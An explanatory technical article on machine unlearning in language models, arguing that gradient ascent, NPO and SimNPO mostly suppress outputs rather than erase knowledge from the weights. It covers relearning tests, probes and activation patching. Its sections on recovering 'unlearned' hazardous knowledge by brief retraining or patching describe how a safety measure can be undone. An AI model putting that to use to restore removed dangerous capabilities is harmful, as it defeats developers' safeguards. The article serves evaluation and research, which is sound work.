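# Why gradient-ascent and preference-based unlearning tends to suppress knowledge instead of erasing it

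## What is the difference between suppressing knowledge and erasing it?

Machine unlearning means trying to remove the effect of some training data from a trained machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, learn to predict the next word from enormous collections of text. The unwanted data may be someone's private details, a copyrighted book or knowledge that would help in building a weapon. Part of the demand for unlearning is legal. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to demand deletion of their personal data, and the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training.

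Training a new model without the offending documents takes far too much computation when the model has billions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), as Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. Developers therefore usually take the finished model and train it a little further, using two sets of text. The forget set contains texts or questions that represent the knowledge to remove, and the retain set contains texts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Training works by lowering a number called the loss, and unlearning usually combines a forget loss, computed on the forget set, with a retain loss, computed on the retain set. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), two of the most common methods, both reduce the probability of the forget texts; they differ mainly in how strongly they keep reducing it once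 it is low. The model's utility is how much it can still do afterwards of what it was meant to keep.

Ren and colleagues write the aim as a formula. Let $p^*$ be the output distribution of a model that someone did retrain without the forget data, the retrained reference. The unlearned model's distribution $p_u$ should then be the closest one to $p^*$ that the method can reach:

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

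Here $D$ is some measure of distance and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of reachable distributions. The formula contains only outputs. Most of the trouble with unlearning arises because two models can give the same outputs on every question anyone tries and still have different information in their weights.

### Where a fact sits in a transformer

Suppose a retired rower has one short Wikipedia article, from which a model learned that she grew up in Trieste. Given her name and the words "grew up in", the model continues with "Trieste".

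Most modern LLMs are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or parts of words) and process them through a stack of layers. At each token position the model carries a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. A post on the Alignment Forum, *gears level mental models of transformer interpretability*, describes the stream as a channel through which the parts of the model communicate. In the notation of Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, the update at layer $\ell$ is

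$$X^{\ell+1} = X^{\ell} + M^{\ell} + A^{\ell}$$

where $A^{\ell}$ comes from attention and $M^{\ell}$ from the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions, so that the position of "in" can receive what the earlier positions hold about the rower. The MLP works on each position separately, and interpretability researchers regard it as the main store of facts.

An MLP layer consists of many neurons. Each neuron compares the incoming vector with a pattern of its own and produces a number, the coefficient $m_i$, which measures how strongly the neuron is active on this input. It then adds its value vector $v_i$, a fixed direction in the weights, to the stream in that proportion:

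$$M = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

This picture goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which conjectured that the pattern matches certain inputs and the value vector represents the tokens likely to follow them. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents it as one interpretation among others. The picture is also oversimplified, since facts do not occupy units of their own. Shankar and colleagues describe them as entangled with one another and distributed over many weights.

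The interpretability group Bau Lab explains that after the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model then converts the logits into probabilities. "Trieste" gets the highest score if the sum includes enough value vectors that favour it.

Training could stop the model from answering "Trieste" in more than one way. It could rewrite the value vectors that favour that answer. It could also leave those vectors alone and shrink their coefficients whenever the rower's name appears, or have a late layer add something that cancels their effect. The output looks the same in each case, but only the first method changes the stored content.

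### Two standards of erasure

Suppression means that a model stops expressing knowledge that its weights still hold. Asked where the rower grew up, a suppressed model outputs "I don't know" or the wrong town, but anyone who can examine or train the weights can still easily recover "Trieste". Erasure means that nobody can recover the knowledge from the weights more easily than from a model that never learned it. The definition needs this comparison because a few steps of training will teach almost any model where one rower grew up, so relearning the fact is a sign of suppression only if the unlearned model does it in fewer steps than a model that never learned it.

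Much of the literature uses another standard, equivalence to a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026, International Conference on Machine Learning) defines this formally. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set, $\Theta_R$ the model trained on $D \setminus F$, and $\Theta'$ the unlearned model. Both models are random variables because training involves chance. Unlearning is exact if $\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$, meaning that the two models have the same probability distribution over weights. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions is below a tolerance $\tau$.

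The rower example shows how a model can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose the deletion request covers her Wikipedia article, but an old newspaper report elsewhere in the training data also mentions her childhood in Trieste. A model retrained without the Wikipedia article still learns the fact from the newspaper. An unlearned model that answers "Trieste" matches the retrained model, although the fact is still in its weights. A model that has lost the fact entirely differs from the retrained model, even though nobody can recover the fact from it. Yoon and colleagues discuss this kind of case as an objection to their view and accept the consequence. They reply that if authorized data contain the information, a correctly unlearned model should be able to give it.

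The standards can also diverge because the approximate definition allows the distance between models to be measured by their behaviour on some set of prompts. Without the newspaper, the retrained reference model has to guess, and it might guess Italian towns in certain proportions. A suppressed model that guesses in the same proportions matches it perfectly by this measure, even though "Trieste" is still in the weights. Comparison with a retrained model therefore protects against suppression only if it covers more than ordinary answers.

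Shankar and colleagues distinguish between behavioural suppression, weakened internal representations, and "true forgetting". They define true forgetting as equivalence to a model trained without the forget set, and assume that this also leaves nothing for an attacker to recover. That assumption holds only if the forget set contains every source of the knowledge. It often will for private details in one document, but it almost certainly won't for knowledge of virology, which textbooks and papers repeat in thousands of forms.

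### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for the retraining standard and use different terms for other aims. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of output likelihood, and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method that disturbs the model's internal activations on forget text, as obfuscation. Ren and colleagues had instead grouped gradient ascent and NPO with methods intended to remove knowledge. The two classifications are compatible because Ren and colleagues sort methods by their purpose, while Yoon and colleagues sort them by what they can guarantee.

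The distinction between suppression and erasure affects how unlearning is evaluated. When researchers count every wrong answer on the forget set as a success, a model that refuses everything gets the best score. A model retrained without that data would score worse, because it sometimes gives a partly correct answer from general knowledge. Yoon and colleagues also point out that an ability can remain after a model forgets the examples that produced it. If a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and must later remove the data, the data still influences the model if it fails on those particular problems but keeps the resulting skill.

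Critics can answer that nobody is going to retrain a frontier model just to get a reference, and that the developer may lack the records to do so. Yoon and colleagues concede that retraining may be impractical. They ask authors who lack a retrained reference to name the best available substitute or describe their aim as non-disclosure. They also consider it a reasonable compromise to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, provided that each qualifier comes with a stated guarantee. Their approach seems right for deletion requests, because the law on these concerns particular data. It is less helpful for dangerous knowledge, because a model that matches its retrained reference might still be dangerous.

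The two most common benchmarks in this literature differ in whether a retrained reference is available. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, trained models on them, and set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The invented facts appear nowhere else, so the two standards of erasure nearly coincide, and producing a retrained reference takes little compute because only the brief final training needs repeating. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. No defined part of the training data corresponds to that knowledge, so the benchmark has no retrained reference.

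### The relearning test

A model may fail to answer whether its knowledge has been suppressed or erased, so researchers look for signs that the knowledge is still there. The most common method is to train the unlearned model briefly on a small amount of text and measure how much of the lost knowledge returns. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a version without training, in which the tester puts related material in the prompt. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark paper, describes the purpose as checking whether information hidden from the outputs remains in the weights. Fast recovery suggests that it does, because such brief training seems insufficient to teach the model that much from scratch.

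But the training may have taught the model the fact again. The most obvious case is training on a text that says "Trieste" and then asking about Trieste. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) rules this out by assuming that the relearning data give no direct information about the test questions, but that isn't enough. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, as if it were recovering knowledge, though it had none to recover. The researchers say the questions concern different invented people, so nothing should have carried over, and they attribute the rise to regularities in the benchmark itself.

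*BLUR* found that models recovered more of the forgotten knowledge when the relearning text was closer to the forgotten subject. Suppression and erasure could both explain this, since related text might restore access to a stored fact or help the model infer an erased one.

The control is to give the retrained reference the same brief training and compare the gains. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) do this in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, training each model for a single pass over the forget set. If the unlearned model gains more than the reference, fresh teaching does not explain the difference. Where no reference exists, as with WMDP, Feng and colleagues recommend fixing and reporting an "injection budget", a limit on how much new information the test may put into the model. This is much weaker because there is no agreed way to measure that information.

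The test can also miss knowledge. Feng and colleagues found that relearning took fewer examples when its data had the same format as the unlearning data, so a tester who picks the wrong format may conclude too early that nothing is left. The result also depends on how answers are scored. On WMDP's biology questions, relearned models tended to regain their original accuracy when scored by the probabilities of the letters A to D. They showed no similar recovery when scored by the probabilities of the written-out answers, least of all after NPO.

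### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's internal activations. To test for the rower's home town, a researcher could collect activations for many athletes, train a probe to predict where each grew up, and apply it to the rower's activations. If the prediction is correct, the activations contain information from which someone can work out the answer, but the model may no longer be able to use it.

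Because a probe is trained, it may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model knows. The activations contain the rower's name, and a probe with enough examples could learn that Italian surnames go with Italian towns. It would then do well on a model that had never read about the rower. The control is to train an identical probe on the activations of the retrained reference and count only the difference between the two probes' scores. It also helps to train a probe on randomly shuffled answers, which exposes memorization, and to score every probe on people absent from its training data.

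A probe's failure to recover knowledge is weak evidence that the knowledge was erased. Li and colleagues reported that linear probes could not recover the knowledge RMU was meant to remove and took this as a sign of robustness, but a linear probe finds only information that a weighted sum of the activations can reveal. The logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding matrix to intermediate layers without any training, has a related problem. Lee and colleagues tested a model trained to prefer answers such as "I don't know". On one TOFU question, the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801 out of 1, while activation patching gave 0.209. They attribute the difference to a shift in the internal representation during unlearning, which made the fixed matrix misread information that later layers could still use.

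### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state during one run with the corresponding part from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an introductory example in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again and overwrites one activation with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Patching a working state into a broken run shows which states are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching a broken state into a working run shows which states are necessary for it.

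For unlearning, the two runs use the same question but different models. Hong and colleagues copied attention outputs and MLP coefficients from the original model into the unlearned one, whose predictions then moved back towards the original's. This suggests that the rest of the unlearned model can still produce the knowledge once those parts behave as before. However, the patch itself may have supplied the answer. By the last layers, the original model's activations for the rower's question largely encode "Trieste", and a model that had never heard of her might also give that answer if it received them. Testing this would require making the same patch in a retrained reference model and checking whether the answer appears. The study's targets were well-known concepts that LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B had learned in pretraining, so a true reference would have required pretraining again.

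Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by copying in the other direction. They insert hidden states from the unlearned model into the original and measure how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. The original already has the fact, so the patch can only interfere with recalling it. A small fall doesn't always mean the unlearned model kept the fact, because the original's later layers can sometimes reconstruct the answer from states that lack it. So they first make the same patch with states from the retrained reference, and exclude layers where the log-probability falls by 0.05 or less. At each remaining layer, they calculate the share of the knowledge that is gone by dividing the fall with the unlearned model's states by the fall with the reference's states, and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. At layer 11 in the question above, the log-probability fell by 0.838 with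 the reference's states and by 0.088 with the unlearned model's, a share of about a tenth.

Their full score averages these shares over layers, giving more weight to layers where the reference's states do more damage. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it separated 30 models trained with the forget data from 30 trained without it almost perfectly (0.971, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The evidence so far comes only from TOFU, with short factual answers. Because the score is capped at 1, it cannot distinguish a model that has lost the fact from one whose activations are too damaged to be used, so Lee and colleagues want utility measured alongside it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) raises the same worry about patching in general, that a copied state may not fit the run that receives it. It proposes also patching in unrelated states to see how much harm any foreign state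 would do.

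## What do gradient ascent and negative preference optimization reward?

The forget set pairs each prompt $x$ with a text $y$ that the model should stop producing. In TOFU, $x$ is a question about an invented author and $y$ is the answer. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the whole of $y$ after $x$. The model predicts one token at a time, so this probability is a product, and its logarithm is a sum over the $|y|$ tokens of the answer:

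$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, averaged over the training texts. Below, $\mathbb{E}_F$ is an average over the forget set and $\mathbb{E}_R$ an average over the retain set.

### Gradient ascent, with and without a retain term

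Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the prediction loss on the forget set and minimizes the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_F[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual rationale for gradient ascent, which is that training lowered the loss on the texts to be forgotten, so raising it should approximately undo the training. The argument is loose because gradient ascent starts from the finished model, with no record of how the model learned them.

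Gradient difference adds the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set, with a weight $\lambda \geq 0$ that sets how much the retain set counts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GD}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{GA}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_R[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

Another variant replaces the retain loss with a penalty for drifting away from the original model on the retain set. Write $\pi_0$ for the model before unlearning. (Most papers write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and call it the reference model, but it is the model that still has the knowledge, so it is the opposite of the retrained reference.) The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

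$$\mathcal{L}_{GA+KL}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{GA}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_R\big[D_{KL}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x))\big], \qquad D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over the possible outputs $v$. The retain loss in gradient difference depends only on the probability of the text that follows, whereas the KL penalty compares the whole distribution with the original one. The penalty is zero, and at its minimum, when unlearning starts, so it has no effect until the first step has changed the model.

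### The push on a single token

To see what ascent does, it helps to look at the logits, the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. If token $j$ has logit $z_j$ and probability $p_j$, and the forget text continues with the target token $t$, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_j} = \mathbb{1}[j = t] - p_j$$

where $\mathbb{1}[j=t]$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Ascent moves against this gradient. Apart from the learning rate, it pushes the target's logit by $-(1-p_t)$ and every other logit by $+p_j$.

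In the rower example, if the model gives "Trieste" a probability of 0.90, "Venice" 0.08 and "Milan" 0.02 after "grew up in", ascent pushes their logits by −0.10, +0.08 and +0.02. Once training has brought "Trieste" down to 0.01, the push on it is −0.99, about ten times as strong as at the start, although the model has almost stopped giving the answer. Ordinary training pushes the target up by $1-p_t$, which shrinks towards zero as the model learns the text, so training slows down. Ascent pushes the target down by the same amount, so its push grows as the target becomes less likely and then stays near full strength.

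The ascent loss has no lower bound. Lowering the probability of "Trieste" from 1 to 0.01 reduces the loss by 4.6, and lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces it by another 4.6, though no user would notice the second drop. The loss also doesn't specify what should replace "Trieste". In the example, most of the upward push goes to "Venice" because it was already the runner-up, regardless of what a retrained reference would guess.

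### From preference optimization to NPO

NPO comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training chatbots on pairs of answers that people have ranked. For each prompt there is a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$, and DPO minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

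where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\beta > 0$ controls how soon the loss levels off as the model departs from the original. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the original model, or when the dispreferred answer loses it.

A forget set supplies texts to avoid and no texts to prefer. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat each forget text as a $y_l$, delete the $y_w$ term and double the constant in front:

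$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F[\log(1+r)], \qquad r = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The two forms are equal because $-\log\sigma(-t) = \log(1+e^t)$. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \mathbb{E}_F\big[W\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad W = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

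Gradient ascent uses the same gradient expression with $W = 1$. NPO changes only the weight on each forget text, which starts at 1 and falls as the text becomes less probable than it was originally.

Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO turns into ascent as $\beta$ goes to zero, and the argument is short. Let $R = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$ be the log-ratio for one text, so that $r = e^{\beta R}$. When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta R} \approx 1 + \beta R$, and therefore

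$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta R}) \approx \frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\frac{\beta R}{2}\right) \approx \frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + R$$

Training cannot change the first term, and $R$ differs from $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ only by the constant $\log \pi_0(y \mid x)$. Dropping these constants leaves the ascent loss. In the same limit, $r$ goes to 1, and therefore so does $W$.

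How soon does the weight fade in practice? Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, a benchmark for unlearning news articles and the Harry Potter books, fixed $\beta$ at 0.1. At that value:

| Log-ratio $R$ of the whole answer | Average factor per token, if the answer has 20 tokens | $r$ | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| −20 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| −50 | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.01 |

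The log-ratio adds up over tokens, so a long answer reaches −50 while each of its tokens is still fairly probable. A short answer takes much longer to get there. If "Trieste" is the entire answer and its probability has fallen from 0.90 to 0.01, the log-ratio is only −4.5 and $W$ is 0.78. NPO then pushes the logit by −0.77, not much less than gradient ascent's −0.99.

NPO's loss cannot go below zero, and it approaches zero only as the probability of the forget text does. Further suppression therefore reduces the loss by less and less, but NPO never rewards stopping at a sensible level. A model that never saw the forget set still gives some probability to the answers in it. In the TOFU experiments in *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the retrained reference model gave them a length-adjusted probability of about 0.15, compared with 0.99 for the original model. Neither gradient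 ascent nor NPO has a term that favors 0.15 over 0.0001.

### SimNPO

Fan and colleagues object to NPO's use of the original model as its reference. When unlearning starts, the model being trained is identical to the original, so $W$ is 1 for every forget text, however well the model had learned it. They found that the weights stayed close to 1 during the first pass over the forget set, and that NPO reduced utility more early on than their own method did. They also found that NPO did worse on short answers, as the arithmetic above suggests. Its forget quality, a statistical measure of closeness to the retrained reference where 1 is best, was 0.58 for the shorter half of the forget answers and 0.81 for the longer half.

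Their alternative, SimNPO, drops $\pi_0$ and divides the log-probability by the length of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SimNPO}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The margin $\gamma \geq 0$ makes the condition for having forgotten a text stricter, and they normally set it to zero. In that case the gradient is again a weighted version of ascent:

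$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{SimNPO} = \mathbb{E}_F\left[\frac{2s}{1+s}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right], \qquad s = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}$$

The quantity $\pi_\theta^{1/|y|}$ is the average probability per token (a geometric mean), so the fading now depends on how probable a typical token is, not on the answer's length. As $\beta$ goes to zero, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each text weighted by $1/|y|$. The same $\beta$ has different effects in NPO and SimNPO. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an average token probability of 0.01, SimNPO's fading factor $2s/(1+s)$ is still 0.77, so it needs a much larger $\beta$ before its updates fade noticeably.

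On the TOFU task of forgetting ten authors, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99 and NPO 0.79, with almost the same utility (0.58 and 0.57). SimNPO's forget quality also declined more slowly when Fan and colleagues trained both models again on a fifth of the forget set. This is some evidence that SimNPO forgets better, but they did not run the same training on the retrained reference model as a control.

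### Catastrophic collapse

NPO was a response to a practical failure of gradient ascent that Zhang and colleagues called catastrophic collapse. In 2024 they ran gradient ascent alone on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat for ten passes through the forget set. Utility quickly dropped to zero. Forget quality rose briefly and then dropped as well, and the model ended up producing gibberish.

When the model had to forget two authors, gradient ascent and gradient difference both reached their best forget quality at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated sharply, even though gradient difference includes a retain loss. With ten or twenty authors, neither method's forget quality reached 0.05, the level above which the researchers counted forgetting as meaningful. Forget quality under NPO rose to a plateau and stayed there for several epochs. With twenty authors, NPO plus a retain loss was the only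 method tested that forgot meaningfully while keeping most of the model's utility.

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by how fast each method moves away from the original model. They prove the difference in speed for logistic regression, a simple two-label classifier, assuming that there are at least as many weights as forget examples and that the examples' inputs barely overlap. They measure distance by how far the classifier's scores on the forget examples have moved. This distance grows in proportion to the number of steps $t$ under ascent and like $\log t$ under NPO.

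The push on the logits gives the intuition. Suppose that a full-strength step lowers the log-probability of a forget answer by 1. Ascent then reaches the log-ratios −10, −20 and −50 of the table above after 10, 20 and 50 steps. NPO's steps shrink with $W$. If $u = -R$ is the distance covered so far, then $du/dt = W$, which solves to

$$t = \frac{e^{\beta u}-1}{2\beta} + \frac{u}{2}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the same three points take about 14, 42 and 760 steps. The methods behave almost identically at first but differ greatly later, which fits both the early resemblance that Fan and colleagues measured and the plateau that Zhang and colleagues saw. But NPO also keeps drifting, because a logarithm has no upper limit. The theorem is about stability in logistic regression, which has no inner layers where knowledge could survive unexpressed.

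Gradient ascent's bad reputation may come partly from poor tuning. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, concluded that with well-chosen settings, older methods such as the variants of ascent improve greatly and can rival or outperform newer ones. NPO's stability also has limits. In tests on MUSE, Lee, Huang and colleagues found that it removed memorized text effectively but sharply reduced utility.

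### How each method trades forgetting against utility

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, tried to measure this trade-off step by step. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be a risk, a number that rises when the model does worse on some set of texts. A small training step on the unlearning loss $\mathcal{L}_u$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the risk by about $-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{R}^\top\nabla\mathcal{L}_u$. The researchers call the dot product the gradient effect, or G-effect, and compute it at each step $t$ for the forget set and for everything else:

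$$e_u^{(t)} = \nabla\mathcal{R}(F;\theta^{(t)})^\top\nabla\mathcal{L}_u(F;\theta^{(t)}), \qquad e_r^{(t)} = \nabla\mathcal{R}(D\setminus F;\theta^{(t)})^\top\nabla\mathcal{L}_u(F;\theta^{(t)})$$

A strongly negative $e_u$ means that the step makes the model worse on the forget set, as intended. A negative $e_r$ means that the step also makes the model worse on other data, so ideally $e_r$ would be zero or positive.

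The experiments used Llama-2-7B and the TOFU task of forgetting ten authors, for about 60 steps. Under gradient ascent, $e_u$ fell from about zero to −350,000. The damage to other data followed the same curve at a similar scale, and was most severe between steps 20 and 40. The effect was larger in the early layers than in the middle and late ones. Towards the end the values returned close to zero, but by then the harm had accumulated. These small values can be consistent with an undiminished push on the logits, because the gradient on a weight also depends on how strongly that weight can still move the logits. The effect stayed large in the output layer, which produces the logits directly.

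Wang and colleagues blame a factor they call inverse confidence. Since $\nabla\log p = \frac{1}{p}\nabla p$, ascent multiplies the gradient of each token's probability by $1/p$, which becomes huge for tokens the model has already stopped predicting. At the logits, this factor cancels the natural fading of the gradient. The derivative $\partial p_t/\partial z_t = p_t(1-p_t)$ shrinks as $p_t$ falls, but multiplying it by $1/p_t$ leaves $1-p_t$, so the push stays bounded but doesn't fade. Their remedy, weighted gradient ascent, restores the fading by multiplying each token's term by $p^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the push on "Trieste" at a probability of 0.01 would be about −0.01 instead of −0.99.

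NPO produced much less forgetting than gradient ascent and did much less damage. Besides slowing unlearning overall, its weight $W$ tended to be larger for forget texts whose removal did little damage elsewhere. This protects utility, but these texts often contributed little to forgetting as well. In some cases, NPO also gave substantial weight to texts whose removal was damaging. Token-wise NPO, which computes the weight separately for each token, was better at separating forgetting from damage.

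The study then scored the finished models, with a KL penalty on the retain set added to every method. Extraction strength is roughly the share of a text that a model can complete by itself after the shortest sufficient opening, so it should be high on retained text and low on forget text. For the ten-author task with Llama-2-7B:

| Method | Extraction strength, retained text | Extraction strength, forget text | Utility | Forget quality (log of p-value, higher is better) |
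|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 | −32.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −12.4 |
| NPO | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.53 | −10.0 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.64 | −16.3 |
| Token-wise NPO | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.63 | −32.1 |

NPO clearly preserves more utility than plain ascent here, but the model still loses most of the text it was meant to retain. With only two authors to forget, the methods were close, with extraction strength on retained text at 0.43 for ascent and 0.48 for NPO.

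The last column counts against the new methods. Token-wise NPO almost eliminated the forget texts, yet in this test it was exactly as easy to distinguish from the retrained reference as the original model was. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement and favour their methods because these preserve more of the model. They also warn that the G-effect rests on a first-order approximation, and that likelihood may be a misleading sign of what knowledge a model holds. The second warning is important here because their risk $\mathcal{R}$ is the prediction loss. A strongly negative $e_u$ means that the forget texts are becoming less probable, but it doesn't measure whether the facts are leaving the weights.

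### Only the probability of given text

For any single forget text, the losses of ascent, NPO and SimNPO all fall whenever $\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ falls. By the chain rule, their gradients are positive multiples of the same vector, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so from the same starting weights all three push the model in the same direction on that text. They differ in how far they push and in how they balance one text against another. The retain loss and the KL penalty add other directions, but they also depend only on output probabilities on chosen text. The objective has no term for value vectors, intermediate activations or paraphrases missing from the forget set. If shrinking a coefficient lowers the probability as much as rewriting the stored fact, the forget loss is the same for both changes. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes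 SimNPO as focused on "suppressing the generation of target responses".

Even ordinary tests show that a model can stop reproducing a text while keeping much of the knowledge in it. On the news articles in MUSE, Fan and colleagues scored how closely each model reproduced the forget articles and how well it answered questions about them, both out of 100. NPO cut the reproduction score from 58 to 3, well below the 21 scored by a reference model retrained without those articles. It cut the question score only from 63 to 57, while the reference model scored 33. Gradient difference cut the question score to 31, but it also roughly halved the score on questions about articles the model was supposed to keep, from 54 to 28, so much of the apparent forgetting may be general damage.

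## Why can a loss on output probabilities not tell the two apart?

If the forget set contains the pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, the forget losses of gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO all have the form

$$\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) = \ell\big(\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1),\dots,\pi_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)\big)$$

where the function $\ell$ varies from method to method. Two settings of the weights that give the same probabilities on these texts therefore have the same forget loss, whatever else differs between them. There are a great many such settings, because a model has billions of weights and the largest forgetting task in TOFU contains only 400 answers.

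Some of these settings still hold the knowledge. Suppose a single neuron supplies the rower's home town. Its coefficient on the question is 3, and its value vector adds 2 to the logit of "Trieste" for each unit of the coefficient, so it contributes 6. Training could cut the coefficient to 0 and leave the value vector alone, or keep the coefficient at 3 and reduce the value vector to zero. The contribution is 0 in both cases, so the outputs and the forget loss are the same. But setting the coefficient back to 3 restores the full contribution only in the first case, because in the second the value vector is zero.

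The gradient leads to the same conclusion. The forget loss pushes on a value vector $v_i$ in proportion to the neuron's coefficient:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_f}{\partial v_i} = \sum m_i\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_f}{\partial M}$$

where the sum runs over the token positions in the forget texts. Once $m_i$ is zero at all of them, the forget loss no longer changes $v_i$, however long training continues. A retain loss or KL penalty measures only outputs too, so it doesn't remove the ambiguity.

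*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves a related result, that a classifier can match a retrained model's outputs on every example in the data and still have different internal representations. This difference alone doesn't show leftover knowledge, because a model could rotate all its hidden vectors and undo the rotation in the output layer without knowing anything extra. The paper's experiments are more informative. On a set of small photographs, an unlearning method called SCRUB cut accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% and kept 99% on the rest. On a similarity scale where 1 is identical, its representations of the forgotten class scored 0.517 against ten retrained models, while another retrained model scored 0.800. The original model had scored 0.580, so unlearning had moved the representations further from those of the retrained models. Some of that distance may be damage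 rather than leftover knowledge.

### The loss permits suppression but does not require it

This argument does not show that training will lead to suppression. Whether training shrinks the coefficient or the value vector depends on the initial weights and how training updates them, which the next section covers.

*Hidden not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports very different results from the same output loss. The researchers trained a small network to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then penalized its output for one feature. In the models discussed here, that feature shared an axis with another, pointing the opposite way. When the compressing half of the network was frozen, the penalized output detected its feature barely better than chance (0.504, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Resetting one number, the output's bias, to its earlier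 value raised the score to 0.820.

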